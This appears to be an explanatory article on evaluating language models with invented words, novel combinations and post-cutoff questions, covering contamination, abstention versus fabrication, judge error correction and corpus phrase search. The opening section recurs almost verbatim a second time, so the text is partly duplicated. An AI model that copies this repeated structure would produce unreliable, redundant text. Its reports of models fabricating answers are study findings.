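# Testing language models on concepts far from their training data

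## What it means for a concept to be far from the training data

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a piece of text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models that have learned from much of the public web, plus books and computer code, so most questions people type into them resemble something in that text. To test models on questions that don't, researchers ask about invented words, recent events, rules nobody uses, and ordinary things combined in ways nobody has written down. The model sometimes works out a correct answer from what it has learned or from information in the question, and sometimes makes something up and states it as fact. The two kinds of answer can look alike, and much of the work in this field is on telling them apart.

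### How a model learns, and what a right answer proves

The training corpus is the body of text from which a model learned to predict words. Software splits this text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If the token that actually comes next had probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is near 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce the average penalty. Even a small training run uses a lot of text by human standards. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) trained a model with 124 million parameters for 98,000 steps, each on 480 passages of 1,024 tokens, or about 48 billion tokens in total. The average penalty ended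 near 2.9, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about one in eighteen.

After pretraining, a model can continue text but answers questions unreliably, so developers train it further. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) studied Olmo 3, whose training data anyone can inspect and whose later training stages are typical. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimisation raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one, and reinforcement learning rewards answers that score well. These stages also expose the model to text, so a search for what it has seen has to cover them.

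This training procedure does not distinguish between memorizing a sentence and learning the rule behind it. Both lower the penalty, and both produce the right answer to a familiar question.

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. In *The Child's Learning of English Morphology* (1958), Jean Berko pointed out that a child who gives "witches" as the plural of "witch" may have memorised it, but a child who gives "gutches" as the plural of "gutch", an invented bird, must have a rule. She showed picture cards to children aged four to seven, told them, for example, "This is a wug", and had them finish a sentence about two of the creatures. In this case, 91% of them said "wugs". The same share gave "glasses" as the plural of "glass", but only 36% gave "tasses" as the plural of the invented "tass". A test made only of real words would have missed that more than half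 the children knew "glasses" but had no rule they could apply to a new word of the same shape.

Berko made up her words, so she could be fairly sure no child had heard them. People who test language models can seldom be as sure of what a model has seen, because most developers keep their training data private. Anna Rogers argued in the proceedings of *GenBench* (2023), a workshop on generalisation in language technology, that nobody had yet established any "emergent" property of large models, in the sense of generalisation beyond the training data, and that the field lacked a method for doing so. Open corpora have since made such generalisation easier to establish, at least for models whose training data is public.

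### Four levels of novelty

A single question about legs can be moved step by step away from the corpus.

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Seen before | How many legs does a spider have? |
| Novel combination | How many legs do seven spiders and four herons have in total? |
| Partly unseen | How many legs do seven spiders and four trelks have in total? |
| Wholly unseen | How many morfs does a trelk have? |

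Any web-sized corpus contains the plain spider question and its answer. The parts of a novel combination, here the animals, the numbers and the addition, all occur in the corpus, but never together in this way. A partly unseen query combines something familiar with something absent from the corpus, in this case an invented animal. In a wholly unseen query, all the essential parts are absent and only the grammar is familiar.

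Nobody can be certain that the heron question is new without searching the corpus. If a search finds no match, that shows only that the question is unattested, meaning it was not found in the text searched.

Distance is also different from difficulty. Multiplying two six-digit numbers usually involves a novel combination and is quite hard, while the question about spiders and trelks is easy once the prompt says that a trelk has six legs. Careful studies therefore include a matched control, the same task in familiar terms. Here the control could ask about seven spiders and four beetles, since beetles also have six legs. If a model gets that question wrong too, its error on the original can't be attributed to the unfamiliar concept.

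### New questions, old methods and new answers

The question about herons is new, but the method (multiply, then add) and the answer, 64, are old. Many tests that look novel likewise put new wording on a method the model may already have learned. Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's data for semantic duplicates, which are training examples that share the logical core of a test item in different words, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. One item in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the corpus contained a differently written function that does the same job. The search covered all of the later-stage data but only 1% of the pretraining text, yet it found duplicates for every MBPP item and for 76% of the problems tested from CodeForces, a competitive programming site.

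A test can also be far from the training data because its answers are unlike those in training. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017), which started the modern line of work, can be read as an example. Lake and Baroni built a miniature language, SCAN, with 13 words and 20,910 possible commands. Each command translates into a sequence of actions, so "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP and "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP. They trained recurrent neural networks, the standard design for translation at the time, on some of the commands and tested them on the rest. When they trained on a random 80% of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the remaining ones right. When they trained only on commands whose answers had up to 22 actions and tested on those with 24 or more, the best score was 20.8%, although every word in the test was familiar.

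Lake and Baroni then taught the networks a command only in isolation and tested them on it in combination. The best network scored 90.3% for "turn left" and 1.2% for "jump". The combined commands were equally new in both cases, but the action LTURN had appeared in the answers to many other training commands, such as "walk left", while JUMP had appeared only in the answer to "jump". Adding 8 combined "jump" commands to the training data raised accuracy on the others to 38.3%, and adding 32 raised it to 88.4%. They concluded that such networks generalise well from many examples but do not extract rules the way a person would. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes a follow-up by the same group that held back arrangements of familiar words, such as "jump around right", and reached the same conclusion.

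Later results count against that verdict as a claim about neural networks in general. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, repeated the "jump" test with a transformer, the design behind today's language models. Trained in the ordinary way, it failed 99.27% of the time. It failed only 0.22% of the time when trained on a stream of small tasks in which the words kept changing their meanings, so that it had to infer each meaning from the examples supplied. It still got every one of the longer answers wrong. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, changed the data instead of the training method. They added invented verbs and sentence patterns to SCAN while keeping the amount of text roughly constant, and accuracy on a nearly absent verb or pattern rose from around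 0–3% to somewhere between 60% and 90%. Earlier studies had found new structures much harder than new words, but Moisio and colleagues found no significant difference when the training variety was equal. How well a network handles novel combinations depends a good deal on how varied its training text was, so a failure on one is, by itself, weak evidence about the design.

### Unfamiliar words and unfamiliar ideas

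The four levels are based on wording, which can be new even when the idea is familiar. In their 2023 study, Lake and Baroni also taught people a made-up language in which "dax" meant a red circle and "fep" meant "three times", so "dax fep" called for three red circles. The words were new to everyone, but people already understood red and tripling. Given 14 worked examples, they produced exactly the right sequence in 80.7% of cases.

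Zeng and colleagues tested the reverse case, in which the training problems contain a symbol but not the concept. They trained models on sums such as 2−1+4+5=10, where the symbol 0 appears as the last digit of an answer, and held back every problem in which zero is a number in its own right, such as 3−3=0. None of the models learned to handle zero, however good they became at the other sums. Mixing 64 zero problems into the 10,000 training problems raised the accuracy on such problems above 60% for the model pretrained on English text.

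Zeng and colleagues regard zero as a special case, and I would put less weight on that than on the failure itself.

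## What it means for a concept to be far from the training data

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a piece of text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models trained on much of the public web, plus books and computer code, so most questions people type into them resemble something in that text. To test a model on questions that don't, researchers ask about invented words, recent events, rules nobody uses, and ordinary things combined in ways nobody has written down. Sometimes the model derives a correct answer from its training or from information in the question, and sometimes it gives a made-up answer as fact. The two can look alike, and much of the work in this field involves telling them apart.

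### How a model learns, and what a right answer proves

The training corpus is the body of text from which a model learned to predict words. Software splits this text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model takes in a sequence of tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If the token that actually comes next had probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is near 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. During this stage, called pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce the average penalty. Even a small training run uses a large amount of text by human standards. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) trained a model with 124 million parameters for 98,000 steps, each on 480 passages of 1,024 tokens, or about 48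 billion tokens in total. The average penalty ended near 2.9, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about one in eighteen.

After pretraining, a model can continue text but answers questions unreliably, so developers train it further. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) studies Olmo 3, a model whose training data anyone can inspect and whose later training stages are typical. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimisation raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one, and reinforcement learning rewards answers that score well. These stages also expose the model to text, so a search of its training data has to include them.

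This procedure does not distinguish between memorizing a sentence and learning the rule behind it, because both lower the penalty. Both also produce the right answer to a familiar question.

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. In *The Child's Learning of English Morphology* (1958), Jean Berko pointed out that a child who gives "witches" as the plural of "witch" may have memorised it, but a child who gives "gutches" for two of an invented bird called a gutch must have a rule. She showed picture cards to children between four and seven, told them, for example, "This is a wug", and had them finish a sentence about two of the creatures. Of these children, 91% said "wugs". The same share could turn "glass" into "glasses", but only 36% could turn the invented "tass" into "tasses". A test made only of real words would have missed that more than half the children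 knew "glasses" without having a rule they could apply to a new word of the same shape.

Berko made up her words, so she could be fairly sure no child had heard them. People who test language models can seldom be as sure that a concept is new to the model, because most developers keep their training data private. In the proceedings of *GenBench* (2023), a workshop on generalisation in language technology, Anna Rogers argued that nobody had yet established any "emergent" property of large models, in the sense of generalisation beyond the training data, and that the field lacked a method for doing so. Open corpora have since made such generalisation easier to test, at least for the models trained on them.

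### Four levels of novelty

A question about legs can move away from the corpus step by step.

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Seen before | How many legs does a spider have? |
| Novel combination | How many legs do seven spiders and four herons have in total? |
| Partly unseen | How many legs do seven spiders and four trelks have in total? |
| Wholly unseen | How many morfs does a trelk have? |

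Any web-sized corpus contains the plain spider question and its answer. In a novel combination, all the parts occur in the corpus, here the animals, the numbers and the addition, but never together in this way. A partly unseen query combines something familiar with something absent from the corpus, in this case an invented animal. In a wholly unseen query, all the essential parts are absent and only the grammar is familiar.

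Nobody can be certain that the heron question is new without searching the corpus. If the search finds nothing, that shows only that the question does not appear in the text searched, and someone may still have written it elsewhere.

Distance is also different from difficulty. Multiplying two six-digit numbers is usually a novel combination and quite hard, while the question about spiders and trelks becomes easy once the prompt adds that a trelk has six legs. Careful studies therefore include a matched control, which is the same task in familiar terms. Here, the control could replace trelks with beetles, which also have six legs. If a model also gets seven spiders and four beetles wrong, the unfamiliar concept is not the cause of the error.

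### New questions, old methods and new answers

The question about herons is new, but its method (multiply, then add) and its answer (64) are not. Many tests that look novel are like this, and a model can already have learned the whole method without having seen the wording. Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's data for semantic duplicates, which are training examples that share the logical core of a test item in different words, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. For example, one item in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the corpus contained a differently written function that does the same job. The search covered all of the later-stage data but only 1% of the pretraining text, and it still found semantic duplicates for every MBPP item and for 76% of the test problems from CodeForces, a competitive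 programming site.

A test can also be far from the training data because its answers are unlike those in training. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017), which started the modern line of work, can be read as a test of this kind. It introduced SCAN, a miniature language with 13 words and 20,910 possible commands, each of which translates into a sequence of actions. For example, "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP, and "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent neural networks, then the standard design for translation, on some of the commands and tested them on the rest. When they trained on a random 80% of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the remaining ones right. When they trained only on commands with answers of up to 22 actions and tested on those with answers of 24 or more, the best score was 20.8%, although every word in the test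 had appeared in training.

Lake and Baroni then taught the networks a command only in isolation and tested it in combination with other words. The best network scored 90.3% for "turn left" and 1.2% for "jump". The combined commands were equally new in both cases, but the network had seen the action LTURN in the answers to many other commands, such as "walk left", and JUMP only in the answer to "jump". Giving the network 8 combined "jump" commands in training raised its score on the others to 38.3%, and giving it 32 raised the score to 88.4%. Lake and Baroni concluded that such networks generalise well from many examples but do not extract rules the way a person would. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes a follow-up by the same group that held back arrangements of familiar words, such as "jump around right", and reached the same conclusion.

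Later results count against that verdict as a claim about neural networks in general. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, repeated the "jump" test with a transformer, the design behind today's language models. It failed 99.27% of the time after ordinary training, but only 0.22% of the time after training on many small tasks in which the words kept changing their meanings, so that it had to work out each meaning from the examples supplied. It still got every one of the longer answers wrong. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, kept the training method but added invented verbs and sentence patterns to SCAN, holding the amount of text roughly constant. Accuracy on a verb or pattern that the training data showed only in its simplest form rose from around 0–3%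 to between 60% and 90%. Earlier studies had found new structures much harder than new words, but Moisio and colleagues found no significant difference when the training data was equally varied in both. A network's ability to handle novel combinations depends a good deal on how varied its training text was, so a failure on one is not, by itself, much evidence about the network's design.

### Unfamiliar words and unfamiliar ideas

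The four levels are based on the words in a text, which can be new even when the ideas they express are familiar. In their 2023 study, Lake and Baroni also taught people a made-up language in which "dax" meant a red circle and "fep" meant "three times", so "dax fep" meant three red circles. These were new words for the familiar ideas of red and tripling. Given 14 worked examples, people produced exactly the right sequence in 80.7% of cases.

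Zeng and colleagues tested the reverse case. They trained models on sums such as 2−1+4+5=10, where the symbol 0 appears as the last digit of an answer, but held back every problem in which zero is a number in its own right, such as 3−3=0. The models had therefore seen the symbol but not the concept. None of them learned to handle zero, however good they became at the other sums. Including 64 zero problems among the 10,000 in training was enough to raise the accuracy of a model pretrained on English text above 60%. The researchers treat zero as a special case, but some of the difficulty may come from its position at the end of the range, with neighbours on only one side. When they held back the other digits one at a time, the middle digits were the easiest, and nine was among the hardest, along with zero.

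### Correct answers, abstentions and fabrications

Suppose someone asks a model how many legs seven spiders and four trelks have in total, without explaining what a trelk is. The model may abstain by saying that it does not know what a trelk is or that there may be no such animal. Or it may fabricate an answer, such as that trelks are four-legged marsh dwellers and the total is 72, although no correct total exists. If the prompt adds that a trelk has six legs, the correct answer is 80 and abstaining is a mistake. Answering 80 then counts as generalisation, since the model could not have copied the answer from the corpus. Without the added sentence, the same answer would have been a fabrication, so grading an answer to a novel question requires checking what the prompt supplied.

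An invented answer is a fabrication only if it is presented as fact, so it also matters whether the prompt invites a guess. Lake and Baroni gave 29 people instructions in made-up words, with no examples, and asked for plausible responses. Seventeen of them gave one colour per word, in the order of the words. These people invented their answers because they were asked to, and nobody was misled.

A model that declined every odd-looking question would never fabricate an answer, but it would be useless. Testers therefore look for selective abstention, which means declining questions about things that do not exist, such as invented entities, and still answering questions about things that do. People do not do this perfectly either. When Berko asked children to compare dogs that were more and more "quirky", some said they did not know. Asked for the plural of "tass", 62% said "two tass", and she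 noted that they answered "with a great deal of conviction".

### Contamination and knowledge cutoffs

Contamination is the presence of test material, or close copies of it, in the training corpus. Berko's test is now contaminated because articles such as The American Scholar's *What Toddlers Know They Don’t Know About Plurals* print the wug question with its answer. A model trained on web text can therefore answer "wugs" correctly without having learned any rule for plurals.

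Professional tests have the same problem. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software tasks that developers used from 2024 to measure models' programming skill. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes using one model to try to get three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to recite the tasks. All three could reproduce the original human fix or the exact wording of the task description for at least some tasks, and Google's model did so from a task's identification number. This doesn't show that most successes were recall, but it does mean the score reflects an unknown mix of recall and skill, and OpenAI stopped reporting it.

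Close copies are harder to catch than exact ones. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the semantic duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues found. They estimated that such duplicates make up about 4 in 10,000 training items, and fine-tuning on data with that share of duplicates raised scores on *other* items of MuSR, a set of reasoning problems, by 10 to 11 percentage points. The gains mostly did not carry over to related tests, but the evidence for this is weaker because the model scored barely above chance on the test paired with MuSR before fine-tuning.

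One way to avoid contamination is to ask about events after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training corpus contains no text. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page, for example, gives January 2026 as the cutoff for a model released that June. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) found that the effective cutoff, the point to which a model's knowledge of a given source actually reaches, often differs drastically from the reported one, because new snapshots of the web contain many old pages and deduplication software misses many near-copies. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a test built from dated news events, found several partial cutoffs within a single model and gaps of months to years between stated and measured dates. A model may therefore know almost nothing about an event from shortly before its official cutoff. In the same test, smaller models were less likely to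 decline questions about events after their cutoff and more likely to make up an answer.

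## Building queries at a chosen distance

Researchers can draw unfamiliar questions from recent events or write their own. Writing their own lets them choose which parts are unfamiliar. They usually start from a task the model already does well when it is stated in familiar terms, because otherwise a failure could come from the task itself.

*MAGNIFICO* (Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2023) used the task of translating plain-English questions about a database into SQL, the standard language for querying one. It gave 24 new meanings to words and phrases and explained them in the prompt, for example that "overpaid" refers to people with a salary above 30,000. Each question had a base version that spelled the meaning out, so the model had to write the same SQL without learning anything new. Some small models did poorly even on the base versions, and the paper left out any meaning for which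 a model got fewer than 5% of these right. This threshold is low, since a score of 6% on the base versions leaves almost no room to measure a drop.

### Changing one part at a time

Replacing the herons in "seven spiders and four herons" with trelks changes one thing. If the tester also renames the legs and rewords the question, a drop in accuracy could come from any of the changes or from their combination. Adding changes can also make a question much harder. Patel and colleagues found that all the models they tested struggled when a question contained two new meanings, and most got almost none of these questions right.

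They also kept the meaning fixed and varied only the word for it. For "lowest", the plausible word was "baseline", as in "the station with the baseline latitude". The foreign word was a random string of letters, which tests whether a model can attach a meaning to a string that has none. The misleading word was an ordinary one whose usual meaning conflicts with the new one, as "highest" would here. This tests whether the model can set aside a meaning it has already learned.

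Each model's score was its accuracy with the new word divided by its accuracy on the base version, capped at 100%. Scores tended to fall as the word's usual meaning moved away from the new one, so misleading words were the hardest. The difference between plausible and foreign words was sometimes small. With eight of the meanings explained in one sentence each, GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, scored 91% on plausible words and 86% on foreign ones. StarCoder, an open model for programming, scored 79% and 81%.

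Newer tests of this kind use words that people have actually coined. *CNeo-Bench* (2026) contains 4,759 Chinese examples, including both new words and old words with new meanings. *KoAGE* (2026), which covers Korean, reports that a model tends to keep its existing analysis of a familiar word even when the prompt supplies the correct definition. Real coinages are more natural than random strings, but they may have appeared in a model's training data, so the tester has less control.

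### Altering the properties of real things

A tester can also invent the concept that a query asks about. For *ALCUNA*, Yin, Huang and Wan (2023) made 3,554 artificial organisms by editing entries from the Encyclopedia of Life, an online database of species. The Alcuna, which gives the test its name, starts as a copy of the alpaca. It keeps some of the alpaca's properties, such as its diet, and loses others, such as its life span. The program changes some of the values, for example by adding random noise to numbers such as body mass, scaled to a tenth of the value. The Alcuna also gains a few properties from a close relative, the vicuña. The result is new but still believable as an animal. The test has 84,351 questions about these organisms, and the prompt supplies each organism's properties.

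The questions test three abilities. Some ask only for a property that the prompt states. Others ask about a property that differs between the Alcuna and the alpaca, so a model that answers from memory gets it wrong. A third group requires combining the new facts with facts learned in training. For example, the prompt lists the jaguar as the Alcuna's predator, and the question asks what competes with that predator. With worked examples and step-by-step reasoning in the prompt, ChatGPT scored 82%, 75% and 38% on the three groups.

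Yin and colleagues attributed the low scores on the third group to difficulty connecting new knowledge with old. To check this, they put the missing facts about the jaguar and other real organisms into the prompt for three weaker models. ChatGLM's score rose from 27% to 44%, but Alpaca's and Vicuna's rose by less than four points and stayed below 34%. I think poor reasoning must have been a large part of the problem for those two, since the prompt now contained everything they needed.

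### A matched control for every item

With invented items alone, it is hard to tell whether a model that fails on the Alcuna is unable to do the reasoning or lacks the background knowledge it normally relies on. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach by pairing every invented item with a real one. Its two sets of generated documents have the same sentences and the same links between facts, but one set is about real people and places and the other uses invented names. Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, and because Toronto becomes Metrovale, the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. The questions are also paired. For example, a model is asked who the city where Ryan Reynolds, or his invented counterpart, was born is named after.

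The knowledge advantage is *P*(real) − *P*(invented), a model's score on the real version minus its score on the invented one. Both versions require the same reasoning, so the difference measures how much familiarity helps. Without any documents, the six models scored about 20 out of 100 on the real questions and close to zero on the invented ones, which is good evidence that they had not memorized the invented answers. When Gu and colleagues put the relevant documents in the prompt, the models did at least as well on the invented version as on the real one. The advantage remained when the models had to find the documents through a search system, mainly because the search worked less well with invented names. Without the control of supplying the documents directly, that gap could easily have been attributed to the models' reasoning.

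### Checking the new items

An invented item fails as a test if it is so odd that any reader would reject it, if it has no clear answer, or if it turns out to exist.

Testers can ask people to rate how plausible invented terms are. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) recombined pieces of real names into more than 60,000 non-existent ones and had two people rate a sample on a five-point scale. Invented terms averaged 3.9 and rare real terms 3.5, with no significant difference. This is weak evidence that the invented terms are as plausible as real ones, because the raters barely agreed on these terms and only ten real terms were included. The invented names of events and works also seemed clearly less specific than real ones. Such flaws matter because models fabricate more about plausible names than about odd ones.

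Someone needs to check by hand that the questions can be answered. Yin and colleagues had ChatGPT write their question templates, then read 100 single-step and 100 multi-step questions and found 98% and 95% correct, respectively. If 5% of the questions are faulty, a perfect model might score only about 95%.

Checking that an item is new is harder. *Twin Worlds* (2026) accepts an invented name only if all three models under test reply that they don't recognise it. This removes obvious collisions with existing names, but a name may be in a model's training data even if the model fails to recognise it when asked. Where the training corpus is public, searching it gives stronger evidence.

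### Length, token splitting and wording

Explaining an invented word makes the prompt longer, and longer prompts can distract a model. The simplest control is to add the same amount of text to the familiar version. For example, the question about spiders and beetles can include the familiar fact "A beetle has six legs". *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) used filler text as this control. On a set of school maths problems, Qwen3.5-9B scored 84.5% normally, 84.0% with filler and 56.9% with swapped-letter typos, so the odd spelling caused the drop, not the extra length. But filler can also lower scores. When Yin and colleagues added facts about irrelevant organisms to the prompt, ChatGLM's score on the third group of questions fell from 27% to 19%.

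Odd spelling also changes how the software splits a word into tokens. Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudowords as probes*, give two invented Italian words as examples. GPT-4o receives "mesetta" as "mes" and "etta", and "-etta" is a real Italian ending meaning "small". It receives "silargloipe" as "sil", "arg", "lo" and "ipe", which give little hint of a meaning. Chen and colleagues also asked models which of two invented words was closer in meaning to a real one, and compared their choices with those of Italian speakers in an earlier experiment. Only one of the ten combinations of model and prompt agreed with people more often than chance, so testers can't rely on their own sense of what an invented word suggests to judge what it suggests to a model.

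To control for tokenization, *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) keeps only invented words that split into exactly three tokens. Yin and colleagues instead built names such as "Alcuna" from the tokens of related animals' names, which makes the splits more natural but may also leak hints about the animal. Unusual splits may often be only a modest problem. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) found that models trained to follow instructions were surprisingly robust when ordinary text was split in unusual ways. But a strange split may matter more for an invented word, because the model has no stored meaning to recover.

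The question "What does *affirmoxy* mean?" presumes that the term exists, while "Is *affirmoxy* a real term?" doesn't. Jung and Gonen found that six models fabricated, on average, in 33.4% of answers to questions about meaning and 16.2% of answers to questions about existence. They concluded that models are more likely to fabricate when a question presumes existence. This can't be the whole explanation, because questions about when a term originated also presume that it exists, yet Llama 3.1 8B fabricated in only 1% of its answers to those, compared with 14% of its answers to questions about existence. The type of answer requested also matters. A tester should therefore use identical wording for the invented item and its control, and ask about existence separately.

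### Scoring and a worked example

In this example, which uses illustrative figures, a tester asks a model 100 questions about legs at each of the four levels of novelty. Each question that uses an invented word includes its definition, so every question has a correct answer. The control for a question about seven spiders and four trelks asks about seven spiders and four beetles. The control for the wholly unseen question "How many morfs does a trelk have?" is "How many legs does a beetle have?" Like many benchmarks, the table counts every wrong answer as a fabrication, although a finer scheme would count arithmetic errors separately.

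| Level | Correct | Abstained | Fabricated | Fabricated share of failures | Correct on control | Loss from novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen before | 90 | 5 | 5 | 50% | 90 | 0 |
| Novel combination | 80 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 80 | 0 |
| Partly unseen | 60 | 35 | 5 | 12.5% | 80 | 20 |
| Wholly unseen | 60 | 5 | 35 | 87.5% | 90 | 30 |

Accuracy falls from 90 to 60 on both partly unseen and wholly unseen questions. On partly unseen questions, the model abstains 30 more times, and 5 of its 40 failures (12.5%) are fabrications. On wholly unseen questions, it fabricates 30 more answers, and 35 of its 40 failures (87.5%) are fabrications. A user would much prefer abstentions to fabrications, but accuracy doesn't distinguish between them.

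The control then removes the effect of difficulty. The partly unseen questions need multiplication and addition, and the model's accuracy falls from 90% to 80% when it does the same sums with beetles, so the loss from novelty is (90 − 60) − (90 − 80) = 20 points. The wholly unseen questions need no arithmetic, so their control stays at 90% and novelty accounts for all 30 points. With only 100 questions per level, an accuracy of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the difference between losses of 20 and 30 points could easily be due to chance.

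Real models also differ in this way. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about real entities, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each answered about 38.8% of the questions correctly. Llama gave fabricated answers to 30.0% of the questions and Gemma to 58.7%, which is 49% of Llama's failures and 96% of Gemma's.

Papers use "hallucination rate" for several fractions. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) divides wrong answers by all questions, while *AA-Omniscience* (2025) divides them by the questions the model didn't get fully right. In the example, the model fabricates five answers at each of the seen-before and partly unseen levels. The first formula gives 5% for both, while the second falls from 50% to 12.5% because the model abstains more at the partly unseen level. Both formulas are valid, but a tester who picks one after seeing the results can pick the more flattering one.

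If the tester removes the definitions from the wholly unseen questions, abstaining becomes the only right reply. A model that always replied "I don't know" would score 100 on this version and 0 on the version with definitions, where the answer is in the prompt, so the tester can detect it by running both. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, when instructed to abstain if evidence was missing, fabricated nothing in a test that included both answerable and unanswerable questions, but declined 10% of the answerable ones.

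The scoring rules and the model's settings also need to be fixed before the run. Jung and Gonen found that a model sometimes silently swaps the invented term for a real one and explains that instead, such as explaining the "death-inducing signaling complex" when asked about "death-inducing excitation". The explanation may be accurate, so the scoring rules need to specify how to count it. Settings can also change the results. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models counted letters correctly 80.3% of the time with reasoning switched off and 99.3% with it set to high, and the whole gain came from invented words. One way to organise these preparations is to follow *AGIBenchmark* (2026), which wrote each task with a reference solution and negative controls, ran a pilot, and then froze the tasks before the formal run.

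### Errors by an automated judge

Large tests usually rely on another language model to mark the answers, and its mistakes distort the score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out by how much. Let θ be the true accuracy, *q*₁ the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and *q*₀ the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. The expected score is

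*p* = *q*₁θ + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − θ).

With *q*₁ = 0.9 and *q*₀ = 0.7, a true accuracy of 90% appears as 84% and a true accuracy of 60% appears as 66%. The judge has shrunk a fall of 30 points to 18. Rearranging the formula recovers the true value:

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

To estimate *q*₁ and *q*₀, people mark a sample of the same answers as the judge. Jung and Gonen had four people mark 120 responses, and their judge agreed with the group about as well as any one of the four did. A judge can agree well with people overall and still make one kind of error far more often than the other. The judge in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) marked 10.4% of the elements missing from answers as present, but only 0.1% of those present as missing.

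The correction also fails if the judge marks one side of the comparison less accurately than the other. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example in which one system is truly 2 points better than another, but the judge's acceptance rate for correct answers is 3 percentage points lower for the better system, and the measured difference becomes −0.25 points. Tests of novelty can have this problem because an invented concept such as a trelk is new to the judge too. The tester should give the judge the definition and the reference answer, and estimate its error rates separately for the invented items and their controls.

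## Measuring distance from the training corpus

A tester can't read an entire training corpus, which may run to trillions of tokens, to check that the question about seven spiders and four herons is new. Researchers instead count phrases in the corpus, search it for passages with a similar meaning, or look at the probabilities a model gives to the question. These methods can disagree. For example, a phrase search will never find the word "trelks", but a search by meaning may place a question about trelks close to thousands of ordinary questions about animals.

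### Counting exact phrases

The most direct method is to search the corpus for the phrase itself. Scanning trillions of tokens for every query would be too slow, so *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min et al., 2024) presents a search engine that indexes the corpus in advance. The index is a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there. For the string "aabaca", the sorted texts are "a", "aabaca", "abaca", "aca", "baca", "ca". The entries that start with "a" are next to each other, so a program can count them by finding only the first and the last, which shows that "a" occurs four times. It finds each one by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search, which takes about 40 halvings for a list of 1.4 trillion positions.

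Infini-gram does this with tokens instead of letters. Indexing RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, took about two days on one machine with 128 processors. Counting how often a phrase of any length appears then takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. The index takes up about 10 terabytes, while a plain table of counts for five-token phrases alone would take up 28 terabytes.

The search is case-sensitive, so a search for "trelk" misses "Trelk" at the start of a sentence. For each invented term in PhantomBench, Jung and Gonen added up the counts for four versions: the term as generated, with every word capitalised, with only the first letter capitalised, and in lower case. This still leaves out "TRELK" in a headline and hyphenated or misspelled forms.

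Searches can also miss matches because of how text is split into tokens. Infini-gram's matches must follow token boundaries, according to *API Endpoint*, the documentation for its public search service, so a search for "a" counts the word and not the letter. If the software splits "trelk" into "tre" and "lk" but "trelks" into "tre", "l" and "ks", a search for "trelk" will miss "trelks". Infini-gram mini avoids this by matching characters, according to its own *API Endpoint*, but like infini-gram it is case-sensitive, and it also returns matches inside unrelated words.

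Even a simple corpus search can show that many supposedly invented terms already exist. Of the 109,573 names that Jung and Gonen generated, 28% appeared in Dolma, an open corpus of 2.6 trillion tokens, and 5,549 appeared more than 1,000 times. Jung and Gonen discarded every name they found there and treated the rest as non-existent, although "unattested" would be more accurate. When they gave 2,260 of the remaining terms to a model with web search, it flagged 4.6% as existing. In a separate check, 6.9% had a variant in Dolma, though some variants meant something else. Removing either group changed fabrication rates by at most 1.7 percentage points. Errors of this size can have little effect on an average over thousands of terms, but a tester whose argument depends on one invented word should look it up by hand.

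A count of zero is weaker evidence of distance from the corpus for a whole question than for a single term, because most long sentences are new. Liu and colleagues took documents that were not in their corpus of 360 billion tokens and measured, at each token, the longest run of preceding text that appeared in the corpus. The median run was six tokens. An ordinary fifteen-token question may therefore have no exact match even if the corpus contains many similar questions.

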